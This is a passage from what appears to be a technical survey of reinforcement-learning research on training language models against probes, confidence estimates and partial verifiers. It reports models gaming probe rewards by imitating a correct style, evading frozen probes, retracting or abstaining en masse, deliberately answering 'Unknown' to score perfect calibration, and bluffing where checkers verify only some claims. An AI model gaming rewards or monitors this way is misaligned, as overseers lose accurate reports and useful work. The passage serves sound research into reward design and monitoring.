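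The model had learned to imitate the style of a correct solution. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven stylistic markers, including "step by step" and phrases about checking the answer. In the outcome-trained model's responses, the number of markers had a correlation of 0.32 with accuracy, and 15% of responses had at least three. After the run that started from the earlier model, every response had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. When asked to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46, this model said it would analyze the problem step by step, then gave an equation that used 97 twice. In the other run, the model ended up using a different trick, writing many answers one after another.

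Training against a probe puts much more pressure on it than using it to select answers. Picking the best of 16 answers makes any particular answer at most 16 times as likely as before, so the result is always something the original policy might have written. Training has no such limit, because each update starts from a policy that earlier updates have already changed.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also argue that training changed how the model used the probe's direction, the pattern of activations that the probe measures, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for a change in style. They added the probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect with that of adding a random direction. After the probe-reward run that started from the outcome-trained model, accuracy was 8 points higher with the probe's direction than with a random one at one strength, 4 points higher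 at another and 5 points lower at a third. Each condition had only about 97 attempts, so the 8-point gap could easily be chance. Most of that gap came from the random direction lowering accuracy, since the probe's direction raised accuracy by less than 2 points over no intervention.

### Keeping the true outcome in the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy propose using the probe as a baseline, a number that the training algorithm subtracts from the true reward. With G attempts at a problem, the advantage of attempt i, which determines how strongly training encourages it, would be

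advantageᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(G − 1)) × Σ vⱼ

where rᵢ is the verifier's reward and the sum adds up the probe's success estimates vⱼ for all the other attempts. If the others average 0.7, a correct attempt has an advantage of 0.3 and an attempt with a reward of zero has −0.7.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the expected update. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so pushing every answer up or down by the same amount has no net effect. An attempt's own probe estimate doesn't enter its advantage, so training doesn't reward the policy for raising it. A good baseline can make the updates less noisy. But Yeung and Ramaswamy never ran this version, so the argument for its safety is purely mathematical and its practical benefit is unknown.

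In one version of the training, the reward was the probe's estimate multiplied by the verifier's score, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, whatever the probe's estimate. The useful result is that accuracy didn't collapse. After 100 steps from the earlier model, first-answer accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for training on the verifier alone, but the difference was not significant when counting one attempt per problem (p ≈ 0.18).

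The policy can still game the multiplied reward to some extent. A correct answer with a success estimate of 0.05 earns 0.05, while a wrong but readable one with an estimate of 0.95 earns 0.095. Giving wrong answers zero instead of 0.1 would remove this problem, but the policy would still earn more for correct answers in the style that the probe scores highly.

In a third version, the probe picked four of every eight attempts for the model to learn from, and the verifier supplied their rewards. This version also avoided a collapse, but its gain of 1.5 points was not significant.

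Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that results get better as the probe has less influence on the policy's updates. But every version that avoided the collapse also kept the verifier in the reward, so the experiments can't show whether the verifier or the probe's smaller influence prevented it. Keeping the verifier also means checking attempts throughout training. That is easy for arithmetic, but people often want to train on an estimate because checking takes a lot of work.

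### Probes as rewards for correcting false claims

Long factual answers take a lot of work to check, since someone has to look up every claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT against outcome-trained probes in this setting, and the model improved. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks.

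The model first answered about 21,000 questions several times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, extracted about five million claims from the answers and judged 23% of them false. One probe learned to find claims and another to predict which were false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the policy had to keep it, correct it or retract it, and write a short passage to follow the claim.

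Two further probes supplied the reward. They were trained on 489,260 graded corrections and 138,498 graded retractions to estimate the probability that Gemini would judge a correction or retraction successful. The probes took activations from a frozen copy of the starting model as input. The same copy also judged the text itself, so that illegible passages lost reward and vague ones earned none. Training also included a KL penalty.

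After 360 steps, the full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. For each flagged claim, the system chose the best of 32 corrections and inserted it into the answer before the policy continued writing. Of the 58 points, 35 came from the effect of inserted corrections on the text that followed, and 13 from the corrections themselves. Only 10 came from the policy itself making fewer false claims. The policy still made about 63 claims per answer, so that improvement didn't come from saying less.

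Part of the improvement required training. In the published figures, false claims fell by about 31% for the untrained model and 57% for the trained one, with the same monitoring and one correction per flagged claim.

The next table shows how the policy handled flagged claims when it wrote one passage per claim and the passages were not inserted. Gemini judged the results, and the figures are averages over three seeds.

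| | Before training | Step 60 | Step 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims successfully corrected | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| False claims properly retracted | 13% | 50% | 36% |
| True claims, flagged by mistake, that the policy kept | 37% | 5% | 0% |

By step 60, the policy had mostly learned to retract, which is easier than finding the right fact. Prasad and colleagues had expected this and set a target of 60 corrections for every 40 retractions, with a lower maximum reward for retracting. Corrections later became much more common.

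The last row shows that the policy stopped defending true claims, because keeping a claim never earned a reward. The reward probes had also learned only from claims that Gemini considered false, so they had no examples of true claims to keep. The damage was limited because the monitor flagged only about one true claim per answer, compared with nearly ten false ones.

Several differences from the Countdown study could explain why training didn't collapse. The reward probes read activations from a frozen model, so the policy could change their inputs only through its text. The Countdown runs reloaded the model that supplied the activations from the latest policy each round, so those activations could drift. Prasad and colleagues also had far more graded examples, blocked some kinds of bad text directly, and asked for short passages about one claim at a time. They credit the frozen model and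 the limits on the text, but they didn't test what happens without them.

The researchers may also have stopped training before the policy began to game the probes. The share of successful corrections was still rising at step 360, and they acknowledge that further training could change the result. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so the evaluation would detect a policy that had fooled the probes but not one that had learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes. The researchers did check samples of the verdicts by hand.

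### Penalties that teach inaction

The early shift towards retractions was a mild case of a policy learning an easy way to raise its reward. In experiments by Li and Shi, a penalty for errors made policies stop doing useful work. They trained Qwen3-30B to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. When the only training signal was a penalty for each step that produced an error, success fell to roughly zero in all three runs.

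The penalty was a fixed rule, not a learned failure estimate, so prediction errors did not cause the collapse. The model could avoid all errors by attempting nothing. A perfect failure estimator could create the same incentive if the reward covered only attempted tasks.

Suppose a policy earns R for a success, loses λ for a failure and gets zero for declining. If the chance of failure is q, attempting the task is worthwhile only when

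(1 − q) × R − q × λ > 0, or q < R / (R + λ)

When R and λ are equal, the policy should attempt tasks with less than a 50% chance of failure. If success earns no reward, R is zero, and the policy should attempt nothing that could fail.

Li and Shi therefore combine penalties with a reward for the outcome. On TerminalBench, where an agent carries out tasks with shell commands, they penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a database, and gave credit for useful actions. Violations fell to 0.7 per attempt, from 3.7 when training on outcomes alone, while productive actions rose from about 4 to 13. Success rates were 10% with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The small model rarely solved these tasks under either reward, so the experiment doesn't show how the penalty would affect a capable agent's success rate.

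### Both kinds of estimate under the same pressure

A fair comparison would train two copies of one policy, one to lower its self-predicted failure estimate and the other to lower an outcome-trained estimate. Both copies would have the same tasks, algorithm and limits on how much the policy can change. Researchers would then compare actual failure rates over time. None of the studies described here made this comparison.

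Prasad and colleagues made the closest comparison for outcome-trained probes. They drew 256 possible corrections for each flagged claim from the untrained model, then chose among them using either the reward probes or the model's own ratings from 1 to 10. The probes' choices succeeded almost 15 percentage points more often. But this compares the two methods only for selection, and the Countdown study shows that a method can select well and still work very badly as a training reward.

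Li and Shi compared training on a model's own judgement with training on a fixed rule, not an outcome-trained estimator. In a customer-service task, a 1.7-billion-parameter model checked its own actions for violations. It caught every violation that the rule caught, and 94% of its alarms were correct. Training on its criticism still left task success at zero, with about 0.94 violations per attempt. Training on the rule gave 0.38 violations per attempt and an average success rate of 33%. The standard deviation of the success rate over three runs was 47 points, which is what one run at 100% and two at zero would produce.

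The results were almost identical when the critic was a frozen copy of the model, so changes in the critic during training can't explain the failure. Li and Shi blame the critic's false alarms, which made up 6% of the total. They didn't train on the rule with the same number of false alarms added, so this explanation remains a guess.

In a separate test on airline customer service, the model's own criticism predicted failures better than a set of fixed rules. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures found with the share of alarms that were right, was 0.63, compared with 0.23 for the rules. But 20 rounds of training with the criticism as the reward left the agent with a benchmark score of zero, while training on true outcomes raised the score from 0.09 to 0.50. So self-predicted estimates, too, can predict failures and still work poorly as a training reward. These experiments don't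 show which kind of estimate stays reliable longer when a model is trained against it.

### Frozen and refitted estimators

A frozen estimator still reflects the policy that produced its records, even after training changes that policy. To refit the estimator, researchers run the current policy, grade some of its attempts and add them to the data. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the equivalent loop for chat assistants, in which researchers fit a reward model to human preferences, train the policy against it, sample new responses and repeat.

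In the example with numbered steps, refitting on the new answers would raise the estimate for numbered answers to 40%, the actual failure rate, so numbering would no longer give the policy an advantage. Refitting can therefore correct a mistake that the policy has already exploited, if the new labels are accurate. Keeping the old records is also sensible, because the policy may otherwise return to an earlier trick that the estimator no longer has data on.

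The main cost is grading. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini for every reward in the first 300 steps would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800. At Gemini's rate, grading 1% of the attempts for refitting would have added roughly $3,400. This would have nearly doubled the cost of the rewards, though the total would still have been a small fraction of the cost of grading everything.

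Researchers should randomly choose at least some of the attempts they grade. Prasad and colleagues suggest sending cases to a more expensive verifier when the probe is uncertain, which would save money but could miss the worst gaming. At the end of both Countdown runs, the mean failure estimate was 1%, so few cases would have been uncertain enough to check. Grading 20 random attempts would have been enough to show that most were wrong.

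A reward model can sometimes be updated without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes refitting the model on old examples, with more weight on answers the current policy has become more likely to produce. An answer that has become twice as likely counts twice as much. In the paper's tests on summarisation and chat, this led to better policies than standard training. But reweighting can't add information about kinds of answers that are missing from the old examples.

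Another approach is to lower the reward when the estimator is unsure, which *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists alongside retraining. Researchers often measure that uncertainty by fitting several reward models and seeing where they disagree. This helps only if the models make different mistakes, and models fitted to the same records may all make the same one, such as relying on numbered steps.

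In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models evaded frozen probes but behaved better when researchers kept refitting the probes. The researchers reused the original labelled texts for the refitting, so the experiment didn't test whether fresh outcomes would help.

Even with frequent refitting, the policy can exploit new mistakes in the estimator between rounds. The new records cover only what the policy tries, so the estimator's mistakes elsewhere go undetected until training reaches those cases. As the policy improves, each batch of attempts includes fewer failures to learn from. Refitting also can't correct for a faulty grader or a record that the policy has altered.

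### Predictions that influence outcomes

Refitting also raises a problem with the estimator itself, because once people or software act on its estimates, those estimates help determine the outcomes used to score them. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of failing a task, but a team cancels any attempt with a failure estimate of at least 0.9 and records it as a failure. The accurate estimate of 0.3 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while an estimate of 1 leads the team to cancel the attempt and so gets a perfect score of 0.

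The Brier score normally rewards honesty because the estimate can't change the probability of failure. If the estimate e does affect that probability, so that it becomes q(e), the expected score is

(e − q(e))² + q(e) × (1 − q(e))

The first part still rewards accuracy. The second part now depends on the estimate too, and it is small when either success or failure is nearly certain. A predictor trained to lower this score can therefore do so by making outcomes more predictable, even if that means causing failures.

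*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing this incentive by making training "consequence-invariant". The predictor learns only from a fixed dataset and prior assumptions. Its deployed predictions never generate training updates, and their consequences never affect which version is kept. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training doesn't reward it for bringing those effects about.

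Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this kind of training is unlikely to produce a predictor that steers events towards serious harm. Causing such harm would require many coordinated errors, and nothing in the training would directly favour them. The argument is formal rather than experimental, and it doesn't cover harm from ordinary mistakes or from people who misuse an accurate predictor.

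Refitting an estimator on fresh outcomes breaks their condition, because its earlier estimates shaped the policy that produced those outcomes. How much this matters depends on the training method. Ordinary fitting moves the estimates towards a fixed batch of recorded outcomes, so it doesn't directly reward the estimator for having caused those outcomes. Reinforcement learning on the prediction score does reward this, as does running several estimators and keeping the one that predicted best in use. In the cancellation example, the team could remove much of the problem by letting a random share of the flagged attempts continue and scoring the estimator's warnings only on those.

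The incentive is most direct when the same model makes both the attempt and the prediction, because it could deliberately answer incorrectly and accurately predict that it will fail.

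## Rewarding a model's own estimate by the outcome

When the same model makes both the attempt and the prediction, outcome labels can train the two together. The model answers a question and states a confidence c, so its failure estimate is 1 − c. It receives a reward of f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong. The choice of f and g determines whether the estimates are useful, and some plausible choices train the model to answer incorrectly even when it could answer correctly.

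### Rewarding only correct answers

Most reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p whatever confidence c it states, so this reward doesn't train the model to bring c closer to p.

In practice, confidence tends to rise. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Before training, its average confidence was roughly 93%. After training, it was right 63% of the time, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the same scores a model would get by always stating 100%. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its confidence no longer separated right answers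 from wrong ones better than chance.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can still fall during such training, because accuracy may rise faster than confidence. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 23 points and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other tests, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, got similarly mixed results when they trained Qwen3-8B on maths. Across five tests, the ECE of its written confidence improved from 0.435 to 0.372, but the AUROC worsened from 0.609 to 0.532. They argue that the reward causes overconfidence, because a model can get the maximum reward by putting all its probability on one correct response. But it would get the same reward by spreading that probability over several correct responses, so the reward doesn't require extreme certainty.

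### Rewarding only accurate confidence

Replacing the correctness reward with a proper scoring rule creates a worse problem. Suppose the reward is minus the squared error of c, so f(c) = −(1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². A model that has a chance p of being right and reports c = p gets an average reward of −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 at p = 0.3 and −0.09 at p = 0.9. A model that writes nonsense and reports c = 0 gets a reward of 0, the highest possible.

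Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. In the gaming described in earlier sections, the failure estimate fell without a drop in failures. Here the failure estimate and the failure rate both rise to 1. The model would score perfectly on a calibration test, so researchers also have to track task accuracy.

Damani and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting the squared error from a reward for correctness. Their method, RLCR, uses

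reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one (the reverse of the coding used earlier for failures). At p = 0.3, an honest model states c = 0.3. It earns 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 when it is right and −0.09 when it is wrong, so its average reward is 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09. In general, honest effort earns p².

The relative weight of the two terms matters. If the squared error counts double, a right answer at c = 0.3 earns 0.02 and a wrong one earns −0.18. A model that tries to answer correctly and honestly reports its 0.3 chance of success then earns −0.12 on average. For a chance of success p, the average is p(2p − 1).

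| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Squared error only | Correctness minus squared error | Correctness minus twice the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Deliberately wrong, with c = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the doubled penalty, the model earns more by giving up on any question where its chance p of being right is below 50%. If the squared error is weighted by k, trying to answer and reporting p honestly earns p − kp(1 − p) on average, which is negative when p is below 1 − 1/k. Giving up is therefore never worthwhile when k is 1 or less.

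The model doesn't need to work any of this out during training. If one of several attempts at a hard question happens to be "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, it gets a reward of 0 while the honest attempts average −0.12, so the algorithm makes "Unknown" more likely.

### Three conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues set out three conditions that rule out this kind of hacking.

- **Interpretability:** f(c) rises with c and g(c) falls, so higher confidence earns more when the answer is right and costs more when it is wrong.
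- **Proper scoring:** stating the true probability of being right earns more on average than stating anything else.
- **Best effort:** the average reward for an honest model, p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p), rises with p, so the model always gains by improving its chance of being right.

Their appendix shows that interpretability follows from the other two conditions. Best effort is also simple to test. When p rises slightly, the honest reward changes at the rate f(p) − g(p), because the stated confidence is already at its best value and adjusting it slightly has no effect. This rate is smallest at the lowest confidence, so it is enough to check that a right answer with a confidence near 0 earns at least as much as a wrong one with the same confidence.

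In RLCR, right and wrong answers both earn 0 when the stated confidence is 0, so the reward meets the conditions. With the doubled penalty, a right answer earns −1 at that confidence and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward fails them. The logarithmic score always fails because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 0, and no fixed reward for correctness can offset that. Damani and colleagues had already proved that a bounded proper scoring rule works if the correctness reward is large enough. A reward for correctness alone meets a weaker version of the conditions that allows ties.

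Rewards that meet the conditions can still differ in how they penalise overestimates and underestimates. In RLCR, stating c when the true probability is p lowers the reward by (c − p)² on average, compared with stating p, so an estimate ten points too high is penalised as much as one ten points too low. Tan and colleagues designed other rewards that penalise one direction more heavily. In most of their tests, the resulting models were biased in the expected direction, and training on correctness alone produced the most overconfident models.

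### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with each reward to see whether models would exploit the faulty ones. The datasets included HotpotQA-Modified, in which they had removed two source passages from each question at random, and DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent at three levels of difficulty. The last row shows results for a reward the researchers call the Brier-log hybrid, with f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c).

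| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 39.4 | 41.9 |
| *Fail the conditions* | | | | | | |
| Squared error only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness with logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
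| *Meet the conditions* | | | | | | |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 38.0 | 39.8 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 | 33.1 | 22.6 | 29.2 |

With squared error alone, the model stopped answering correctly on every dataset. With the doubled penalty, it lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy HotpotQA-Modified questions and more than half on hard ones. This matches the calculation, since the model gains by giving up where it expects to fail. By the end of training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The logarithmic reward makes giving up worthwhile below a 65% chance of success instead of 50%, and it did more damage.

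The theory didn't predict every result. The doubled penalty had almost no effect on BigMath, another maths set, where accuracy on hard problems was 31.9%, compared with 32.3% when only correctness was rewarded. It also did little harm on ordinary HotpotQA, but it wiped out accuracy on DeepMath. A faulty reward lets a model score higher by giving up, but training won't necessarily teach it to, and Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether it does.

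The Brier-log hybrid meets all three conditions, but on DeepMath its accuracy was 13 to 20 points below that of correctness-only training. The other rewards that met the conditions stayed within four points of that baseline on every dataset. The conditions establish only which behaviour earns the most, so a model may still learn that behaviour slowly or not at all. The hybrid's accuracy may have been lower because it gives little reward for effort on hard questions. At p = 0.3, honest effort earns 0.05, compared with 0.09 under RLCR and 0.30 under correctness only.

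A reward can also fail the conditions without doing harm. When the researchers gave the logarithmic score a weight of about 0.19, it rewarded giving up only when confidence was below roughly half a per cent, and accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues compared a model trained on its stated confidence with separate estimators trained on outcomes. They used RLCR to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. The model reasoned, gave an answer, wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty and then stated its confidence as a number. The separate estimators were a linear probe and a second Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned as a classifier, both fitted to the recorded successes and failures of a model trained only on correctness.

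| Model and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy on six other tests | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, own statement | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only, own statement | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Correctness only, classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
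| RLCR, own statement | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR did slightly better than the classifier and didn't need a second large model. Neither ranked answers especially well. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, compared with about 0.235 for a constant estimate at the true failure rate. RLCR's advantage over the classifier was larger on the six other tests, where RLCR kept nearly all its ranking ability and the classifier's improvement over guessing fell by about half.

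After training on 15,000 problems, the classifier did better than RLCR on maths tests, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67, though both had an ECE of 0.10. RLCR matched the classifier's ranking on maths only after a warm-up, in which the model was trained on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The warm-up also reduced RLCR's accuracy on tests outside maths from 50.9% to 43.8%. Even without the warm-up, RLCR ranked answers outside maths slightly better than the classifier.

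Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR transfers better. The model writes out its reasoning about its uncertainty, its estimates have to keep up with its changing accuracy during training, and it uses the same internal representations to answer and to judge its answers. They tested the first explanation. When they told the RLCR model to skip its analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the other datasets. When they told the correctness-only model to write an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the others. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the reward, although the other two explanations remain untested.

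An ECE of 0.21 is still high for anyone acting on the model's confidence estimates. On unfamiliar tasks, the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. A small set of graded answers from the new task could correct the overall level of confidence, as it did for other estimators, but it wouldn't remove these contradictions.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that web search made agents severely overconfident because they treated noise in the search results as evidence. Tools that check work, such as code interpreters, reduced this overconfidence. The researchers then trained agents for both accuracy and calibration, and report that the better calibration carried over from a local search environment to the noisy web and to maths.

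### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

RLCR gives one reward to the whole response, so training a model to state its confidence more accurately can also change how it reasons. Ma and colleagues argue that this harms accuracy. Their method, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and the confidence reward only to the tokens of the stated confidence.

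This removes the direct incentive to fail on purpose, because a wrong answer earns nothing through the confidence reward. The separation is incomplete because both parts share the same weights, so training on one can still alter the other.

The table shows averages over five maths tests for Qwen3-8B.

| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
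| Correctness only, written number | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR, written number | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO, written number | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO matched the accuracy of correctness-only training and had the lowest calibration error. The strongest evidence for the separation is in the last row, where removing it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the ECE.

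Some of the accuracy loss attributed to RLCR seems to come from asking the model for a confidence. The correctness-only model lost three points of accuracy when asked to write one down, without any further training. Under the same kind of prompt, RLCR scored only 0.9 points below that model on average, though it lost more on some tests, including a fall from 32.0% to 26.7% on one set of programming problems. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues found little or no loss from the same reward, so the loss seems to depend on the model and the task.

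Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so training that favours right answers also raises confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. But they treat the model's accuracy as fixed when they calculate how to improve calibration. Raising an overconfident model's accuracy also narrows the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, so the conflict isn't inevitable. The proof also concerns single training steps, whereas the best policy under a reward that meets the three conditions is both as accurate as possible and calibrated.

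DCPO has its own flaw, because it scores confidence by absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and the reward for each attempt is minus the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and a target. The target is a weighted average of the share of the eight attempts that were right and whether that particular attempt was right. Using the share makes the target less noisy.

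Suppose the two parts of the target have equal weight, the model is right 30% of the time, and it can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. The target is then about 0.15 for a wrong attempt and 0.65 for a right one. Absolute error is lowest at the median, so the model does best by stating 0.15, which is half the true probability. DCPO's good results show that this bias needn't be serious in practice, perhaps because the model can partly tell its attempts apart.

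Ma and colleagues also tried a separate classifier, which had an average AUROC of only 0.575. They conclude that training only on correctness distorts a model's internal representations too much for later calibration to repair. However, their classifier used only statistics about token probabilities, and those probabilities had an AUROC of 0.749 when used directly. Since the classifier did worse than its own inputs, its result is weak evidence about what a better one could do. The fine-tuned classifier in the RLCR experiments reached an AUROC of 0.78 on maths.

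### Penalties that make abstaining worthwhile

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that most benchmarks discourage this by giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

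Kalai and colleagues propose an old remedy from exams, in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. As with the penalties in the previous section, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above a threshold, here t = L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 3, for example, a model should abstain when it is less than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty, since the right threshold depends on how serious an error would be. A model can then guess freely in a quiz and abstain more often when a mistake would be serious. They call such a test an open rubric.

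The confidence rewards described above combine these penalties across different thresholds. Suppose the model states confidence c, and the trainer then draws a threshold t at random. If c is above t, the model earns 1 for a right answer and loses t / (1 − t) for a wrong one. If c is below t, the model abstains and earns 0. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging over thresholds always gives a reward that meets at least the weaker form of their conditions. RLCR gives threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t), so low thresholds count most. With these weights, an honest model's average reward is p², as before.

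Stating a number is more flexible than abstaining, because the user can choose the threshold afterwards. Training a single model to abstain at different thresholds has also been difficult. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) note that a fixed penalty can't teach a model to adapt, and that earlier attempts with varying targets produced models that treated all the targets alike. They report being the first to train a single model that adjusts to a target accuracy given in the prompt.

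### When the checker can verify only some answers

All these rewards need a checker that can tell right answers from wrong ones. If the checker accepts a certain kind of claim without verifying it, a model earns the most by reporting 100% confidence in such claims, even false ones. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies when these rewards teach a model to bluff.

One of their tasks was to judge whether a short Python function is correct. A model that calls it buggy has to supply an input on which it fails, and a program can check that input. A model that calls it correct supplies nothing, because tests can reveal a bug but can't prove that there is none. In these experiments, the reward gave b for every verdict of "correct" and r for a working counterexample. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b, while an honest attempt earns r with some probability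 p. Honesty should therefore survive if

p × r / b > 1

The researchers measured p before training and compared this rule with the results in seven settings, using models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. When the ratio was well below 1, honesty usually collapsed. In the collapsed runs at the edge of the uncertain range, at most 3% of the verdicts on such items were still honest.

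The same rule shows a risk in training with abstention penalties. "I don't know" is also a claim that no one checks. In the abstention setting, a small model was right on 70% of the grade-school maths problems it answered, so the critical penalty was 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, the model learned to abstain on nearly everything, presumably including problems it could have solved reliably. With a penalty of about 3, one run kept answering. Ideally, a model would abstain only on problems it is uncertain about, but training can teach it to abstain in general before it learns which problems those are.

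Runs slightly below the threshold can recover because the model gets better at the honest task. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on puzzles about whether a statement followed from given rules. They compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's starting success rate, so both gave the same expected reward at first. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell sharply in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The success rate in these runs had risen from 77% to about 87%, which lifted the current ratio above 1. Every lottery run collapsed because better attempts did not increase the reward.

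A larger reward for honest verdicts isn't always better. At a ratio of 3, the two code models classified only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training, because the reward for finding bugs had led them to report bugs that weren't there. On some logic tasks, it worked better to start with a large reward and reduce it once the model's success rate had risen.

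A model that bluffs may still carry information about the truth in its activations. Before training, the researchers fitted a linear probe to detect whether a puzzle's statement followed. Applied unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the probe still had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. A model that always claims the statement follows is wrong exactly when the statement doesn't follow, so the probe's ranking would also identify the model's failures.

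The probe's original cutoff no longer worked: it misclassified between 55% and 98% of the puzzles where the statement didn't follow, because training had shifted their scores towards the other group's. Someone using the probe as a monitor would need new labelled examples to reset the cutoff. The reward didn't use the probe, so the result doesn't show that the probe would still work if the model were trained against it. The evidence comes from one three-billion-parameter model on one kind of synthetic puzzle.
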